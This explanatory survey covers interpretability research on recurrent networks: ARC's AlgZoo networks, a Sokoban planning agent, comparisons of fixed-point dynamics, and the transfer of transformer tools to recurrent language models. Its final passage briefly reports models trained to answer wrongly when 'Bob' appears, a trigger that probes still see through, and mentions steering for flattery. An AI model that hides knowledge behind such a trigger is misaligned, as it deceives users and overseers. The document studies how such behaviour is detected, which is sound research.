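The strict standard comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. In January 2026 it released the AlgZoo networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for understanding a network completely. ARC requires an explanation of why a network performs well to yield a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. Running the network on 10,000 examples and counting the mistakes doesn't qualify, because it relies on the network behaving the same way on examples nobody has run. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, applies the same rule to a network's parts. If two units are correlated on 100 examples, the explanation can't rely on their being correlated in general.

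A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. If a network chooses among ten answers, someone could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One test is to compare the estimate with random sampling. For the same amount of computation, the estimate should be at least as close to the true accuracy, on average, as the result of running the network on random inputs. This is demanding, since 10,000 random runs will typically measure an accuracy of 95% to within about 0.2 percentage points. However, ARC's *Competing with sampling* notes that sampling becomes extremely slow when the event of interest is rare. For example, 10,000 runs will probably miss a failure that happens on one input in a million.

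The other way is surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin toss. Finding that a weight is positive, when it could as easily have been negative, adds one bit. Finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The total includes every check that the explanation relies on, plus any surprise left in the network's accuracy given the estimate. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. Training has to produce some coincidences to make a network work, and a full explanation shouldn't have to include more than those. Nobody can measure the bits of optimisation exactly, but they can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

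### Two units and two numbers

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied for the longest time take a sequence of numbers and have to give the position of the second-largest. They are plain recurrent networks with ReLU units and an initial hidden state of zero. After the last number, an output layer gives each position a score, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built a two-unit network by hand that always finds it:

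h₁(t+1) = ReLU(−h₁(t) + h₂(t) + x(t))

h₂(t+1) = ReLU(h₁(t) − h₂(t) − x(t))

score for position 1 = h₁ − h₂, and score for position 2 = h₂ − h₁

If the inputs are 3 and then 1, the first input gives (3, −3), which the ReLU turns into (3, 0). The second gives (−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (−2, 2), which becomes (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, where the 1 is.

We can also show, without running the network, that it works for every pair of numbers, so its accuracy is 100%. After the first number a, the difference h₁ − h₂ equals a, whether a is positive or negative. After the second number b, the two units hold ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b), so the scores are b − a and a − b. The first score is higher exactly when a is smaller.

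The trained network with two units has 10 parameters. Its weights have a similar pattern of signs, but they don't cancel exactly. The score for position 2 minus the score for position 1 is

c₁a − c₂b

where c₁ and c₂ are positive numbers that depend on which units are on. There are six such cases, each covering one region of the possible inputs. In four of them, c₁ and c₂ are unequal, but the inequality never changes the answer. In the other two, they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only when a and b are almost the same. From the size of this mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

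The explanation costs about 40 bits of surprise:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Which of c₁ and c₂ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That c₁ and c₂ nearly agree in two regions | 22 |

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that training used, because training probably had to make c₁ and c₂ nearly equal. "The network subtracts one number from the other" would be a fair summary, but it predicts no errors because it leaves out the small mismatch that causes all of them.

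### Why checking every case stops working

ARC explained the 10-parameter network by checking its linear regions one by one. This quickly becomes impossible as sequences get longer, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Within each region, the same units are on for every input. At the next step, some of those inputs may turn a unit on while others turn it off, which splits the region. The almost-linear network from the previous section, z(t+1) = 2z(t) − 4 max(0, z(t)) + 0.5, shows how fast the number of regions can grow. If we plot the state after one step against a starting value between −0.5 and 0.5, the graph has two straight pieces. Each piece covers the whole range of states from −0.5 to 0.5, so the next step bends both, making four pieces. After ten steps there are 1,024 pieces, and after twenty there are more than a million.

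Deep feed-forward networks have the same problem, since each layer can split the regions that earlier layers produced. But each extra feed-forward layer adds weights, which raises the upper limit on how much surprise a full explanation may contain. A recurrent network can run for more steps without adding recurrent weights. ARC's standard may therefore be harder to meet for a recurrent network that runs for many steps than for a feed-forward network of the same depth.

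ARC's next network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers found approximate symmetries in its weights, which let them cover the regions with fewer calculations and less surprise. They produced two estimates of its accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and both were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the smaller one.

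| Units | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Fully understood? | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | yes | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no | 99% |

### The network with 432 parameters

With 16 units and ten steps, checking every region is out of the question. ARC looked instead for units with a recognisable role, and found some. Units 2 and 4 receive almost no input from the rest of the network, and together they keep track of the largest number so far:

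u₂(t+1) = ReLU(u₂(t) + u₄(t))

u₄(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − u₂(t) − u₄(t))

Their sum is the running maximum. Unit 2 holds the maximum up to the previous number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Units 6 and 7 use this information:

u₆(t+1) = ReLU(u₂(t) − x(t))

u₇(t+1) = ReLU(u₂(t) + u₄(t) − x(t))

These equations are approximate, because the real weights are only close to 1, −1 and 0. For the inputs 3, 5 and 1, they give:

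| After reading | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

At the end, unit 7 holds the largest of the three numbers minus the latest one, 5 − 1 = 4. Unit 6 does the same but leaves out the 5, giving 3 − 1 = 2. Unit 1 combines the other four units to leave out the number before the 5. ARC calls a maximum that omits one number a leave-one-out maximum. It helps with this task because, when the largest number is left out, the maximum is the second-largest.

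ARC then built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima, and it reached 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But the handmade network needs 22 units and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't be using the same design in full. Most of the 11 units that ARC hasn't explained have many strong connections, which makes them harder to separate from the rest. The approximations also cause errors that grow as the analysis moves on to more complex units, and ARC hasn't accounted for these errors. ARC therefore knows what several units do, but can't use this to estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

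### Progress since January 2026

Readers of ARC's post attempted the challenge in the comments. One found that a simple formula fits the recurrent input to units 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula adds a multiple of the largest number so far to a multiple of the second-largest, and both multiples depend on how long ago the largest arrived. It accounted for about 99% of the variation, though somewhat less on some subsets of the data. This reader hadn't examined ten of the other units and only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern.

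Another reader, Martin Keane, found that switching off almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy, so the network needs nearly all of its units. Keane also set every input except the two largest to zero, and accuracy rose to 100%. In this simpler setting, the state follows a spiral, and the output layer converts the state's angle into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

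Keane then worked out which units are on at each step. With those fixed, the network is linear, so the steps after the two large numbers combine into a single matrix for each pair of positions. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix has a magnitude between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it comes second.

Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. An account of the simplified case, where the other eight numbers are zero, also can't predict how often the network normally makes mistakes. The network makes none in that case, so those eight numbers must cause them.

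ARC has since made progress on plain feed-forward networks with random, untrained weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which ARC published in May 2026, described a method for estimating such a network's average output over random inputs. The method takes an approximate probability distribution for the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, and sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth as much.

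*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) also reports that the method's estimates were off by less than 30% for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, which would almost certainly not produce even one such event.

This method does not apply to the 432-parameter network, because the network is narrow and trained. The method assumes that the values in each layer roughly follow a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it. Training can make more complicated departures important, and ARC doesn't yet know how to find and track the ones that matter. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, the researcher says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this problem.

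ARC's larger programme depends on explaining a network being not much harder than training it. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director puts the chance of this below 50%. Training produced a solution in the 432-parameter network, but nobody has yet fully explained how that solution works.

### A recurrent network that plans

The most detailed account of a larger recurrent network concerns an agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's output block alone has about 800,000 parameters, nearly 2,000 times as many as the whole AlgZoo network that ARC couldn't explain.

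The agent is recurrent in both time and depth. It runs its three LSTM layers three times before every move and carries its hidden state over to the next move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one hidden unit per square of the board. The agent learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of how its moves change the board. It solves more puzzles when given extra time before its first move, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

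Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the agent's cell state. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. Each probe received only the 32 values that one layer held for that square, yet it predicted far better than probes given the board itself. The predictions for all the squares, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

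These routes changed over time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves, its layers ran 15 more times, and the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately. In some examples, the routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

The researchers then edited the plan. They made 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long route and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random vectors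 of similar size worked in 4% to 34% of cases.

### How the plan grows

Probes can show that a network contains a plan, but not how the weights build it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without probes. In their agent, which has the same design, many individual channels each represent a direction of movement. If the "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the plan is to push a box right from there. They inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels, which hold the planned movements of the boxes and the agent.

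Once the researchers knew where the network stored its plan, they could examine the weights between those parts of the network. Each layer updates a square using a small grid of weights, called a kernel, which covers the square and its neighbours. Some kernels extend a plan. If the "box right" channel is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it one square further right, and a backward kernel activates it one square further left. Other kernels turn corners, but their weights are smaller, so the plan tends to continue straight where possible.

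A plan therefore starts at both the box and the target and grows by about one square per update from each end, so a ten-square gap closes in about five updates. Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The same kernels carry these values back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets another route grow. When two directions compete at one square, their short-term channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins. If two boxes must cross the same square at different times, separate long-term channels store the later push until the earlier one is finished.

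In an earlier study from 2024, some of the same researchers found that the agent often pauses before acting and that its plan changes faster during those pauses. This growth is a likely reason for the pauses, since the plan can keep extending while the agent stays where it is.

### Tests of the planning account

Taufeeque and colleagues first tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one moment to the next. They set a channel's previous values to zero but let the network recompute the channel from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 58%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the share by 41%, compared with 11% for the 37 non-path channels.

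They also tried to change the agent's next move, using 10,000 moments from its games:

| What the researchers edited | How often the agent made the intended move |
|---|---|
| Channels that collect the next move | 99.7% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for boxes | 82.5% |
| Probe direction for the agent | 20.7% |

The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which partly explains their low score. The probes did worse than the corresponding channels because they also weighted channels that merely correlate with the plan.

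Some tests checked predictions that would be hard to make without knowing the mechanism. The agent normally chooses short routes, according to the account because they are complete sooner. The researchers gave it a hidden state containing two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The agent chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter had two, the agent chose the shorter.

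The agent also failed on some boards much larger than the 10-by-10 ones it had trained on. Its path values faded as the routes grew, so Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent kernels by 1.2. The agent could then solve zigzag mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15. The fix is sensitive to the size of the factor because the kernels act at every update. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on one 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop and other values changed chaotically.

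Four more agents, trained separately, developed similar channels and kernels, so the account isn't limited to one lucky network.

### What counts as understanding

The Sokoban account would fail ARC's test, because nobody can use it to calculate how many puzzles the agent will solve. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Even for the box channels, a linear formula based on the board and future moves had a correlation of only 0.66 with the real values, though they consider this a lower limit. To simplify the analysis, they mostly ignored the part of the cell state left over from the previous move, but replacing it with its average reduced the agent's performance by 21%. They also can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan needlessly.

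These gaps matter if the aim is to find rare failures, which may depend on the details the account leaves out. They matter less for many other purposes. Sharkey and colleagues would count an explanation as understanding if it helps people control a network, and this one let researchers redirect the agent and extend the range of puzzles it could solve. ARC's partial explanation of the 432-parameter network was similarly useful because it led to a more accurate network.

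Meeting ARC's standard might not help people understand a network. The method for random networks gives accurate estimates even though those networks have learned nothing a person could name. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

The Sokoban agent was probably easier to describe than its size suggests. Its kernels apply the same weights at every square, and researchers could look for obvious features of the game, such as boxes, squares and directions. In the second-largest task, it isn't obvious which intermediate quantities a network should compute, and the network's 16 units have to perform the whole computation.

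Recurrence alone doesn't explain the difficulty of AlgZoo, which also contains small transformers. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on most of AlgZoo's larger networks. But ARC has spent far more time on the second-largest networks than on the others, so its results don't show whether recurrent networks or transformers are harder to explain. The Sokoban work doesn't settle the comparison either. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a feed-forward residual network that plays the game, but Taufeeque and colleagues traced the weights only in recurrent agents, and they warn that other designs may have learned a different algorithm.

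## How can one tell whether an account of a network's dynamics is right?

A map of fixed points describes only the network that researchers searched. Another network, trained on the same task from different random weights, might work differently, so researchers compare many networks to find out how far an account generalises. The map may also be wrong about the network it describes, for example because the researchers recorded only some of its units. They have to disturb that network and observe how it responds to find out whether the map is right.

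### Do separately trained networks agree?

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, who found line attractors in sentiment classifiers, also ran a much larger comparison in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: remembering three bits, producing a sine wave at a given frequency, and adding up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. The networks covered 96 designs, each trained from 30 random starts. The designs combined four architectures (plain recurrent networks, update-gate networks, GRUs and LSTMs), two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights.

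They first compared the geometry of the networks' hidden states. They kept the directions with most of the variation in each network's states, then found the linear combinations of these that correlated most strongly between two networks. On all three tasks, the results grouped networks by architecture and by nonlinearity, so the geometry depended on the network's design as well as the task.

The fixed points varied much less. For the three-bit task, the researchers started each network 100 times near each of its fixed points and recorded where it ended up. The resulting tables of which fixed points lead to which were very similar across architectures. On the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point for each frequency, with a rotation close to the required speed. On the adding task, every architecture had an approximate line attractor.

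On the adding task, the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the nonlinearity. Plain networks stored the total along one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks spread it over several directions with eigenvalues near 1. The method was also biased towards finding agreement, because it can only compare networks with equal numbers of fixed points. The researchers discarded networks with an unusual number of them, which were under 10% of the total but the most likely to differ from the rest.

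The comparison also showed that geometry can be misleading. In one example, a trained tanh network was more similar to two untrained networks, which couldn't do the task, than to a trained ReLU network.

### How much do solutions vary?

Solutions vary more on other tasks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a few types. Researchers call this variation solution degeneracy.

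To find out what affects it, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 plain tanh networks. The tasks were remembering bits, producing sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They trained each network until its error was about as low as the others', then measured variation at three levels:

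- **Behaviour:** how much the networks' errors differ when a trial, or the delay within it, lasts twice as long as in training.
- **Dynamics:** how much the networks' rules of motion differ, according to a method called dynamical similarity analysis.
- **Weights:** how much the recurrent weights differ after renumbering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible.

| What the researchers increased | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
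|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | falls | rises | falls |
| Feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Number of units | falls | falls | falls |
| Penalties that simplify the weights | falls | falls | falls |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal features rather than using the random ones it started with. Fewer kinds of dynamics can probably solve harder tasks. Harder tasks also require more feature learning, which moves each network's weights further from their random starting values and so further from the weights of other networks. Some of this variation may not affect what the networks do. For example, flipping the sign of a tanh unit needn't change the output, but this measure of variation counts the result as a different network.

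The result for size holds only when feature learning stays constant. With ordinary training, wider networks tend to rely more on their random features, which can make their dynamics vary more.

Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on ordinary trials but their behaviour less alike on longer ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks had fitted the training trials too closely. So a single account that describes the dynamics of fifty networks on familiar inputs may not predict what they all do on unfamiliar ones.

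Agreement between networks can also come from the training method. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers trained networks one after another and penalised each new one for activity that was linearly predictable from its predecessors' activity. The later networks did standard neuroscience tasks without using fixed-point attractors or slow surfaces to keep track of information. They tended to hold it in directions that changed over time, and sometimes did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions. Standard training therefore tends to find the fixed points that thousands of ordinary networks share, but the tasks don't strictly require them.

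A single training run can't show which features of a network's solution would recur in other runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* found that the units behind one rhythm stayed relatively independent of the rest in most runs, while other parts of the solution changed from run to run.

### Comparing rules instead of shapes

Two networks can pass through nearly the same states and still follow different rules. Suppose one unit latches at 0.96, and another starts at 0.96 and copies its previous value at each step. With a little noise, their states look much the same over a short trial. But the latching unit shrinks each disturbance to about 0.17 of its size at every step, while the copying unit keeps it at full size.

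Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to compare the rules. It has four steps.

1. Run both networks and record their states.
2. Expand each record into more dimensions, for example by adding delayed copies, so that a linear rule can approximate nonlinear motion.
3. For each network, fit a matrix A that predicts the next entry in the record from the present one.
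4. Rotate or reflect one matrix to match the other as closely as possible, and measure the difference that remains.

As a formula, the distance is

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that neither a small nor a large distance settles whether two systems compute in the same way. Their standard is conjugacy, which requires a one-to-one relabelling R of the states such that

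R(F(h)) = G(R(h))

where F and G are the two update rules. Updating and then relabelling must give the same result as relabelling and then updating.

DSA can miss a genuine match because relabelling may involve more than rotation. Take the earlier two-unit network

a(t+1) = 0.5 a(t) + 4 b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.5 b(t)

and replace b with c = 4b. The first equation becomes a(t+1) = 0.5 a(t) + c(t), and c halves at each step as b did. Only the unit of measurement has changed, but the formula gives a distance of 3 between the two matrices, because no rotation or reflection can rescale one coordinate.

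DSA can also match systems whose dynamics differ. Godara and colleagues compare two systems whose states are strings of symbols, endless in both directions. The first system uses two symbols and the second uses three. In both, the update shifts the string by one place. The complete linear descriptions of these systems match perfectly after the infinite-dimensional equivalent of a rotation. However, the fixed points are the strings that repeat one symbol forever, so the first system has two and the second has three, and no one-to-one relabelling of states can turn one system into the other.

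Godara and colleagues propose a method that considers only alignments produced by a relabelling of states. They tested it on ten versions of a simple one-variable system, distorting the coordinates by increasing amounts. DSA's distances should have stayed the same, but their correlation with the original distances fell below 0.5, while the new method's correlation stayed close to 1. However, they had given the new method a family of relabellings that included the right one, and nobody would know such a family in advance for a trained network with 100 units.

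Conjugacy may also be too strict for many purposes. If the relabelling has to be continuous, a network with 64 units can't be conjugate to one with 128 over their whole state spaces, even if both store three bits at the corners of a cube. Because of DSA's faults, some of the variation in dynamics that Huang and colleagues found may also reflect differences in coordinates.

### When researchers see only part of the system

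Neuroscientists often fit a recurrent network to brain recordings and then look for attractors in the fitted network. The recordings usually cover a tiny fraction of the cells involved. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested this approach on two artificial networks that add up their inputs in different ways.

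One was a line attractor. The other was a chain, in which each stage passes its value to the next. In the simplest version, with 100 units,

h₁(t+1) = x(t)

hᵢ(t+1) = hᵢ₋₁(t) for the other 99 units

The sum of all the units is then the total of the last 100 inputs. Each input disappears when it reaches the end of the chain. All the eigenvalues are 0, so the chain has no slow direction. Its equations are those of a recurrent network, but signals pass through it once, as in a feed-forward network. Qian and colleagues used a more elaborate chain, with shortcuts to the last stage.

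They recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a five-dimensional linear model to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both appeared to have a line attractor. A common score for line attractors is log₂ of the ratio between the two longest time constants, and neuroscientists have treated any score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next longest. But the chain has no line attractor. A five-dimensional model cannot represent a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only through slow decay.

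The analysis correctly recovered the line attractor in the model that had one, so partial recording doesn't always mislead. But Qian and colleagues also found false fixed points and cycles in nonlinear networks. They add that choosing the smallest model that fits the data favours attractors in the same way. A low-dimensional approximation of an artificial network could therefore mislead researchers even though they can record every unit.

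*CORNN* (2023), which describes a fast fitting method, reports a more encouraging case. A network fitted to part of another network reproduced the recorded units' response when both were given a distracting input that had not occurred in training. But when Qian and colleagues used the same method on 5% of a different network, it produced a cycle that the original didn't have.

### Scoring methods on known dynamics

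Researchers can check a method for finding dynamics by trying it on a system whose dynamics they already know. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) extend their earlier benchmark to five such systems. They train a network on a task, simulate recordings of brain cells from its hidden states, and fit a second model to those recordings. They can then compare the fitted model with the original network. The tasks include the three-bit memory, the 15 tasks that Driscoll and colleagues studied, and controlling a simulated arm.

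A fitted model can reproduce the recordings and still have features that the original lacks. Suppose the original has one variable, z, and the fitted model has z plus an unrelated variable, w, that varies just as much. We can predict z perfectly from the fitted model's state, but this doesn't reveal that w is extra. Versteeg and colleagues therefore also predict in the other direction, from the original's state to the fitted model's. That prediction recovers z but not w, so it explains half the variance and scores 0.5 instead of 1. They note that models with extra features often reproduce recordings better than models without them, so the best-fitting model can be the wrong one.

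Unknown inputs are another source of error. If a method has to infer the inputs as well as the dynamics, it can infer false inputs that push the state along the right path, so that the model's own dynamics contribute nothing. This mistake can't be detected from the recordings alone.

*JEDI* describes a method that generates separate recurrent weights for each trial. The researchers tested it on a network trained on MemoryPro, one of those 15 tasks. The fitted weights gave an approximate ring of fixed points like the one in the original network, but the researchers judged the resemblance from plots. In a separate test with inputs of different frequencies, the eigenvalues of low-rank weights matched those frequencies, while those of unrestricted weights did not.

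A method that scores well on a benchmark may still fail on a system that works differently. For example, it could do well on networks with fixed points and still misclassify Qian and colleagues' chain as a line attractor. Versteeg and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose or build test data that resemble the system they want to study.

### What different interventions settle

Recordings of undisturbed activity are often compatible with several accounts. Interventions can separate them, but each kind answers a different question.

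| Intervention | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Push the state and let the network run | whether there is an attractor there | whether the task depends on it |
| Delete a direction from the state | whether the network needs that direction | what information the direction carries |
| Replace one stored value with another | whether the network can read that value in the proposed code | whether it normally uses a different code |
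| Change the weights | whether the proposed mechanism produces the dynamics | whether other mechanisms contribute |
| Try new inputs | whether the account's predictions hold outside the original data | whether another account predicts the same |

Suppose a network's output stays at 0.96 during a 20-step delay. It could come from a latching unit with w = 2, a line attractor, or the sum of a 100-unit chain. We can tell them apart by pushing the output down to 0.6. The latching unit climbs back toward 0.96, through 0.83, 0.93 and 0.95. The line attractor stays at 0.6, and so does the chain at first. After more than 100 steps, the line attractor is still at 0.6, but the chain has dropped to 0. The direction of the push also matters, because a line attractor keeps only changes along the line.

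Pushing the hidden state can show that an attractor exists, but not that it's useful. Hannagan, for instance, found attracting fixed points in a network whose recurrent part was untrained. Deleting a direction from the hidden state tests usefulness more directly. Researchers need to remove the direction at every step, because the network may otherwise rebuild it. They also need to compare the damage with the damage from removing random directions, as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did for "not" and "extremely". Even then, the damage may occur because deletion puts the network into states it never normally reaches. If deletion does no damage, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

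It also matters whether researchers intervene on the network or on a simplified version of it. In their large comparison, Maheswaranathan and colleagues deleted directions one by one, starting with those that fade fastest, to see how many each design needed to add up its input. They did this in linear approximations of the networks around their fixed points, so the result describes the approximations. Confirming that it holds for the networks themselves would require deleting the same directions while the networks run.

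Changing a network's weights is most informative when an account predicts how large the effect will be. In the linear rank-one network described earlier, for example, n · m determines how long the memory should last. If lowering n · m hardly changed the memory, something else would have to be maintaining it. Strengthening the Sokoban agent's kernels was a looser test of this kind.

Testing a network on new inputs is most useful where rival accounts predict different behavior, as the two accounts of the angle memory do for long delays. Thousands more short trials would hardly help to decide between them. Estimating the network's accuracy from its weights, as ARC requires, is a harder test because the account must also predict how often the network fails.

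### When are two explanations the same?

Two interpretations can look different and still describe the same computation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They also propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is.

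To run the test, researchers make variants of each network by changing only components that play no part in the behaviour, so every variant should have the same interpretation as the original. They then check whether a network's states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer, and near 1 if they are closer only about half the time, as expected by chance.

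Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same solution scored high. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting solutions, so the score also reflects partial similarity. On language models completing a sentence with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of models and 0.13 between them. Earlier researchers had found that the two families solve this task differently.

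The test still requires researchers to know which components matter, and Sun and Toneva applied it only to transformers. It could be less reliable for recurrent networks, because it compares states by how well a linear map can turn one set into the other. Using a similar measure, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found large differences between tanh and ReLU networks, even though the networks stored three bits with nearly the same arrangement of fixed points.

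## Do tools made for transformers work on recurrent language models?

Most tools made for transformers also work on recurrent language models if they operate on the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. State-space and other recurrent language models have one too. But these models also carry a hidden state from token to token, and researchers have had to adapt their tools or build new ones to study it.

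### What the hidden state stores

Each recurrent layer has its own large hidden state of fixed size, usually a set of matrices. *GHOST* (2026), which describes a way to prune Mamba-2, reports 64 × 64 × 128 numbers per layer in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Over 48 layers, that makes about 25 million numbers, or 100 MB. The residual stream of a somewhat larger Mamba-2 model has only 2,560 numbers at each position.

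Gated DeltaNet, one of the most widely used designs, updates each matrix S by

S(t) = α (I − β k kᵀ) S(t−1) + β k vᵀ

and reads from it by

output = S(t)ᵀ q

The layer computes α, β, k, v and q from each token. The key k is a vector of length 1 that determines where in the state matrix to write, and the value v is what to write there. The forget gate α, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything already in the state. The write gate β sets how fully the new value replaces the old one. The query q determines where to read.

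Gated DeltaNet writes the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as writing only the prediction error. For example, suppose values are single numbers and keys have two entries, so the state is two numbers. Let both gates be 1 and the state be (5, 0). The key (1, 0) then returns 5. If the next token has the value 7 for this key, Gated DeltaNet adds the difference of 2, and the state becomes (7, 0). Plain linear attention, an older design that only adds, would add the full 7 and give (12, 0).

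Keys can overlap. If the next token writes 10 at the key (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (10.48, 4.64). The new key correctly returns 10, but the old key now returns 10.48 instead of 7. The update rule therefore allows stored items to interfere, though Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether trained recurrent states use superposition.

Once the gates, key and value are set, the update is linear in S. If a layer's inputs stay constant and its forget gate is below 1, its state moves towards a single fixed point from any starting state. Such a layer can't latch a bit as the tanh unit with w = 2 does. It has to store information by keeping the forget gate close to 1 and not writing to the relevant keys, so a search for attractors would probably reveal little about its memory.

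Most large models with such layers are hybrids, which also contain some ordinary attention layers:

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 Gated DeltaNet | 8 |
| Granite-4.0-H | 36 Mamba-2 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 |

The figures for Nemotron come from Sebastian Raschka, and those for Kimi K3 come from SGLang's *Kimi K3*. Nemotron also has 23 layers of another kind. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which extends Gated DeltaNet with finer-grained gates.

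### Tools that transfer with little change

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues tested three tools made for transformers on Mamba and RWKV. One was steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. For some behaviours, such as flattering the user, it had almost no effect in either model.

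The second was the tuned lens, a linear map trained for each layer to turn the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. The third was probing for a correct answer that the model doesn't give. The researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts with "Alice", where the models answered correctly, still recovered the right answer on "Bob" prompts.

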